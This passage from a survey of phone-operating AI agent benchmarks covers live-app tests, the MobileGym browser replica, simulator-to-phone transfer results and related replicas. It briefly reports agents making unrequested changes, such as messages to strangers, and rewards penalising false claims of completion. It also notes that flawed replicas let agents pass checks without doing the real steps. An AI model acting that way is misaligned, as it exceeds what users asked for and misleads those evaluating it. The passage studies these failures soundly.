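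Other companies' results also suggest that strong models can now complete most tasks in live Chinese apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0% on Xiaomi's RealMobile and 86.2% on Alibaba's benchmark. Seed 2.0 Pro scored 45.4% on AndroidDaily, but 80.0% on RealMobile and 80.8% on vivo's benchmark. The 62.0% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the best models of late 2026 can do, but the 97.5% figure doesn't show that they have solved Sui and colleagues' test.

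### Software still makes the touch

These benchmarks control physical phones through software, without anyone touching the screen. Wu et al. and Sui et al. send actions through ADB, as an emulator harness does. Xiaomi also connects its phones through ADB, although its description of RealMobile doesn't specify which command produces a tap. On vivo's phones, an installed program carries out the actions. Alibaba's system can run several apps at once on virtual displays and send input to each, so an app under test may never appear on the physical screen.

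An injected tap reaches Android as a software event at exact coordinates. It bypasses the touch sensor and lacks a fingertip's drift and uneven contact, though Android still applies its usual gesture rules. These benchmarks therefore test how agents handle real apps, accounts and networks, but they provide no evidence about physical finger contact.

Timing is still a problem. In AndroidDaily, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 14.7 seconds per step, long enough for a live page to change. Sui and colleagues describe a run in which an agent correctly located a cinema in a list, but before the tap arrived, the app inserted an AI-generated answer that pushed the cinema down the screen. The tap landed at the chosen coordinates and opened the wrong page.

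## 2026: Browser replicas of phones, and a test of transfer to a real device

Live apps are hard to use in research because outsiders can't read, reset or copy the records behind them. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by rebuilding the apps inside a web page that looks and behaves like an Android phone. It has 28 imitation apps: 12 copies of popular services, such as WeChat, Alipay, Spotify and Reddit, and 16 system apps, such as Settings and Clock. None of them connects to a real service, so researchers can undo anything an agent does, including transferring money or closing an account.

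Success in a replica matters mainly if it carries over to a real phone. Wu and colleagues tested whether it does by running the same tasks on both, which the real-device benchmarks didn't do.

### A phone stored as text

MobileGym keeps its state as JSON, a text format for structured data. Large collections of posts, products and places are mostly read-only. A smaller layer holds everything the agent can change, including messages, balances and settings. An alarm in that layer might look like this (an invented example, simplified):

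```
{"alarms": [{"time": "07:30", "enabled": false}]}
```

If the task is to turn on the 7:30 alarm, the harness checks whether "enabled" has become true. It can reset the phone in milliseconds by loading a saved copy of the text, or give many agents the same starting point by loading it many times.

Building the 28 apps took about 60 person-days. Developers explored each real app, AI coding agents wrote the imitation, and the developers compared it with the original. The imitations cover the main uses of each app and leave out less common features. The benchmark has 256 test templates and 160 training templates, which vary the wording, the details and the starting data.

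When a task includes a question, the agent must open an app called AnswerSheet and enter its answer in a form. A temperature, for example, goes into a number field, so the harness doesn't have to match "34 degrees" to "34°C". The form adds steps, and an agent that types "34°C" into the number field fails.

### Taps and typing without Android

The agent sees only screenshots and chooses from 17 actions. Nine of them cover most of the work of operating the phone:

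| Action | What the agent specifies |
|---|---|
| CLICK, DOUBLE_TAP, LONG_PRESS | A point |
| TYPE | Text and, optionally, a point to tap first and whether to clear the field |
| SWIPE | Two points; the page keeps gliding afterwards |
| DRAG | Two points; the page stops with the finger |
| ENTER, BACK | Nothing |
| AWAKE | The app to open |

Points lie on a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction. The harness sends actions through Playwright, a tool for controlling web browsers with code. For the "Add alarm" button from the earlier examples, the model would answer CLICK (500, 880), and the software would then take these steps:

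1. It converts the answer to pixels on the 1,080 by 2,400 screenshot, which gives (540, 2112).
2. It scales the point to the browser's own units. If the page is 360 units wide and 800 high, the point becomes (180, 704).
3. It asks the browser which element is at that point.
4. It sends that element the pointer and touch events that a finger would produce, and the app's code responds.
5. It waits 0.8 seconds for the screen to settle and takes a new screenshot.

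Step 3 finds the element on top, so a button that floats over a list receives the tap, as it would on a phone. SWIPE and DRAG let the model choose between a fling and a controlled scroll, which many ADB harnesses don't allow. TYPE can replace old text in one action and works with a simulated Chinese keyboard.

However, the replica doesn't use Android's gesture rules, and its own code determines how far a page glides after a swipe. As in Mobile-Env, the model can't pinch to zoom. A MobileGym score therefore reflects whether the model chose the right action and point, not whether a particular harness's touches would register correctly on a phone.

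The replica also leaves out much of what makes live apps unpredictable. Advertisements, pop-ups and recommendations appear only if someone writes them into the state, and fraud checks and sudden network delays are absent unless researchers model them.

### Running hundreds of copies

Each MobileGym phone needs about 400 MB of memory. Wu and colleagues measured about 4.5 GB for AndroidWorld's emulator and its supporting software, roughly 11 times as much. They ran 256 browser phones on one server with about 100 GB of memory and finished the whole test set in about six minutes. At 4.5 GB each, 256 emulators would need about 1,150 GB.

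The other resource figures overstate the browser's advantage. A MobileGym phone starts in about 3 seconds and AndroidWorld's emulator in 78, but the researchers timed the emulator without the hardware acceleration that usually makes it faster. They give MobileGym's disk use as 50 MB, compared with about 20 GB for AndroidWorld, but the 50 MB covers only the code. With images and other content, the full installation takes about 1.5 GB.

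### Finding unintended changes

MobileGym compares the entire changeable state before and after each attempt and reports any change the task didn't call for, such as extra messages to strangers, which a narrower state check misses. Across nine models, 4.7% to 14.5% of attempts included such changes.

More capable models didn't always cause fewer side effects. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest side-effect rate, 14.5%, although it completed 45.7% of the tasks, the third-best result. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best success rate, 58.8%, and a side-effect rate of 5.5%. Among five small models trained to operate screens, UI-Venus-1.5-8B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B each completed about 15% of the tasks, but the side-effect rate was 7.7% for UI-Venus and 14.1% for GUI-Owl.

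The harness reports any change missing from a task's list of permitted changes as a side effect, even if the change is harmless. The rates also don't indicate severity, since following a stranger's account and sending money to the wrong person each count as an unexpected change.

The replica also let Wu and colleagues test the models on 14 high-risk tasks, including large transfers, bulk deletions and account closures. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 67.9% of its attempts, and the researchers found no explicit refusals. The user had asked for these actions, so completing them isn't necessarily wrong, but the result gives no sign that the model would pause before an irreversible step.

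### From the simulator to a Redmi phone

For the transfer study, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images and text, and compared it with the untrained original.

**Training.** They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The model made eight attempts from an identical starting state, and each received a reward. In Li and colleagues' notation, the training signal for attempt i is

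Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ),

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts earn 1 and six earn 0, the successful ones get about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. In MobileGym the reward was the share of the task's goals that the agent achieved, with reductions for side effects and false claims of completion. Training lasted ten rounds of 96 attempts each. Success on the 256 test tasks rose from 9.4% to 22.2%.

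**Sorting.** Each version of the model had attempted every test task four times in the simulator. The researchers used the results to sort the tasks:

| Group | Original model passed | Trained model passed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large improvement | 0 or 1 of 4 | 3 or 4 of 4 | 26 |
| Already passing | 3 or 4 of 4 | 3 or 4 of 4 | 21 |
| In between | All other combinations | All other combinations | 20 |
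| Large decline | 3 or 4 of 4 | 0 or 1 of 4 | 0 |
| Still failing | 0 or 1 of 4 | 0 or 1 of 4 | 189 |

**Selection.** The large-improvement, already-passing and in-between groups contain 67 tasks. The researchers dropped eight that they couldn't run safely or reproduce on a phone, such as tasks that permanently changed an account or needed an invented meeting history, leaving 59. They also drew 15 tasks at random from the 189 that were still failing.

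**The phone test.** Both versions of the model attempted each of these 74 tasks once on a Redmi Note 12 Turbo with the real apps. Neither version completed any of the 15 tasks from the failing group. codeKK's *mobilegym* (2026), a copy of the project's documentation, gives the results for the other 59:

| Group | Tasks | Simulator, original | Simulator, trained | Phone, original | Phone, trained |
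|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large improvement | 23 | 2.2% | 80.7% | 17.4% | 73.9% |
| Already passing | 18 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| In between | 18 | 12.5% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| **All** | **59** | **33.9%** | **76.7%** | **32.2%** | **72.9%** |

Success rose by 76.7 − 33.9 = 42.8 percentage points in the simulator and by 72.9 − 32.2 = 40.7 points on the phone. The retained gain is the ratio of the two:

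40.7 / 42.8 = 95.1%.

One task shows how training may have helped. The agent had to publish a post in a Reddit community that required a topic label, a rule absent from the training tasks. The original model kept tapping the greyed-out "Post" button until it had used all 60 steps. The trained model tapped the button twice, detected the asterisk beside the label field, chose a label and published the post in 22 steps.

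### What the 95.1% figure supports

On the phone, the trained model completed 43 of the 59 tasks (95% Wilson interval 60.4% to 82.6%), and the original model completed 19 (21.7% to 44.9%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain on these tasks.

The share of the simulator gain that carried over to the phone is much less certain. The gain on the phone was 40.7 points, plus or minus about 16 if the two phone scores are treated as independent. Even if the simulator's 42.8-point gain were exact, the share could be anywhere from about 57% to over 100%. One attempt per task on one phone is too little data to narrow that range.

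The total also combines different effects. The trained model completed 24 more tasks on the phone than the original did, but six of those came from the already-passing group, where it had shown no improvement in the simulator. On the other 41 tasks, it gained the equivalent of about 25 tasks in the simulator and 18 on the phone, so it retained about 71% of the gain. The six extra successes are useful and suggest that training made the model more reliable in the real apps, but they aren't gains that were measured in the simulator.

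The 71% figure may be too low because of how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task could enter the large-improvement group partly because the original model was unlucky in its four simulator attempts or the trained model was lucky. A fresh set of simulator attempts would probably show a smaller gain, and the gain on the phone would then be a larger share of it.

The original model's totals were similar, 33.9% and 32.2%, but its results also differed widely within task groups. It did 35 points worse on the phone in the already-passing group and 15 points better in the large-improvement group. The AnswerSheet form explains part of this, because the phone version of tasks with the form let the model answer in ordinary text. Twelve of the 23 large-improvement tasks used the form. On those 12, the original model scored 2.1% in the simulator and 25.0% on the phone, which accounted for three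 of its four phone successes in the whole group.

The 72.9% success rate applies to a favourable selection of tasks. The trained model would complete about 19% of the full test set if the eight excluded tasks had the same success rate as the 59 and every task in the failing group also failed on the phone. The sample of 15 tasks from the failing group supports the second assumption only loosely. None of the 15 succeeded, but the upper end of the Wilson interval is still 20%, or about 38 of the group's 189 tasks.

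Wu and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as an "existence proof", not a comprehensive study of transfer. They showed that a small model can learn something in a browser that helps it operate a real phone. A larger model that already does well might gain less, and results might differ on other phones or apps.

### Checking the phone results by hand

Wu and colleagues could score simulator runs from the simulator's own state, but they needed another judge for the phone runs. They used Qwen3.6-Plus, a vision-language model, and then reviewed all 118 runs of the 59 tasks themselves. The model misjudged 12 runs (10.2%), passing eight that had failed and failing four that had succeeded. GPT-5.4 also made 12 errors on the same recordings, some of them on different runs.

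Without the manual corrections, the original model would have had about 22 successes instead of 19, and the trained model 44 instead of 43. The phone gain would have been 37.3 points and the retained share 87%. An error rate of one in ten changed the retained share, the main result, by about eight points, even though some errors cancelled out. The judge made no errors on the 30 runs from the failing group, where the failures were obvious, so its accuracy on a mixed set of tasks would be higher than its accuracy on the difficult ones.

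### Changing the appearance of an app

MobileGym's phone test compared one version of each imitation app with one version of the real app. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined how much results depend on the version of an app. Its browser-based platform has a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop, a to-do list and a code editor, none of which imitates a phone or a particular product. Researchers can change the apps' colours, fonts and content by editing a text file.

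The team ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 simple tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to a to-do list. They tried eight variations in appearance and content, including a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, German text and misleading descriptions. The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the variation. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%. For several agents, results differed more than twice as much between variations as within a single one.

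These agents date from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. The tasks are also much simpler than most phone work. D'Oro and colleagues add that the apps lack the depth of commercial products and that nobody separately validated the generated tasks. Even so, the results are a reason to test transfer with several versions of a replica, because a close match with one version could be a coincidence.

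OpenApps also handles side effects more strictly. The agent succeeds only if the complete final state matches the target, so sending the correct message plus an extra one counts as a failure. MobileGym reports a separate side-effect rate, which gives more detail about what went wrong. Ullrich and colleagues left transfer to real apps for future research.

### Other comparisons between replicas and phones

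Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest other paired test, in *Trace2World*. They built 50 browser apps from 1,570 recordings of people using real apps, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model in 40 of them. They then chose 100 tasks in 20 of those apps, before seeing any results, and ran the tasks in the replicas and on real devices with the same goals and step limits. They repeated the training three times.

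| | Original model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 46.3% | 65.0% | 18.7 points |
| Phone | 42.3% | 58.7% | 16.3 points |

On the phone, the trained model kept 87.5% of its gain. This figure deserves more weight than MobileGym's 95.1%, because the simulator results didn't influence the choice of tasks and the researchers trained the model more than once. The trained model had the same result in the replica and on the phone for 85% of the tasks. For 10.7%, it passed in the replica but failed on the phone, so roughly one in six of its replica successes didn't carry over.

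Wang and colleagues also measured how much a replica's accuracy matters. In the delivery app Meituan, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation page. One replica, built with a different method, switched the setting off immediately. An agent using that replica would pass a check of the final setting without ever learning to confirm the change. The team therefore compared two sets of replicas, one checked against the original recordings and the other checked only against tests from the building process itself.

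| How the team checked the replicas | Gain in the replica | Gain on the phone | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against recordings of the real apps | 16.7 points | 15.7 points | 94.0% |
| Against the builder's own tests | 17.7 points | 9.7 points | 54.7% |

The less accurate replicas produced a slightly larger gain in simulation but a much smaller gain on the real phone. A rising simulator score is therefore weak evidence of progress unless someone has checked the replica against the real app.

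All 20 apps in the phone test had replicas in the training set, so the test doesn't show how the model would do in an unfamiliar app. The researchers also excluded irreversible actions. The model's score on AndroidDaily rose from 47.2% to 58.3% although none of the benchmark's tasks were in its training, which is some evidence of wider transfer. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's earlier 235-task version and list Qwen-UI-Agent's 97.5% as a result on that version. This is another reason not to compare the 97.5% with the 62.0% on the later version.

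*PhoneWorld* (2026) describes 34 imitation apps that run on Android itself. Researchers can reset the apps' content, and success is checked automatically. Agents in these apps still depend on Android's gesture rules, which MobileGym leaves out.

Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PhoneBuddy*, used PhoneWorld to train a 4-billion-parameter model and compared three versions of it:

| Training | AndroidWorld | 150 tasks on real phones |
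|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 60.3% | 36.67% |
| Plus practice in real apps | 77.2% | 40.67% |
| Plus practice in real and imitation apps | 83.2% | 45.33% |

The order is the same on both tests, but the gain is 22.9 points on AndroidWorld and only 8.7 on phones. The phone scores correspond to 55, 61 and 68 tasks, so chance could account for the differences between them. The tests also use different tasks, so the ratio of the gains doesn't measure transfer as the figures from MobileGym and Trace2World do. Tang and colleagues conclude that imitation apps should supplement practice in real ones, and report that tasks spanning several apps remain difficult.
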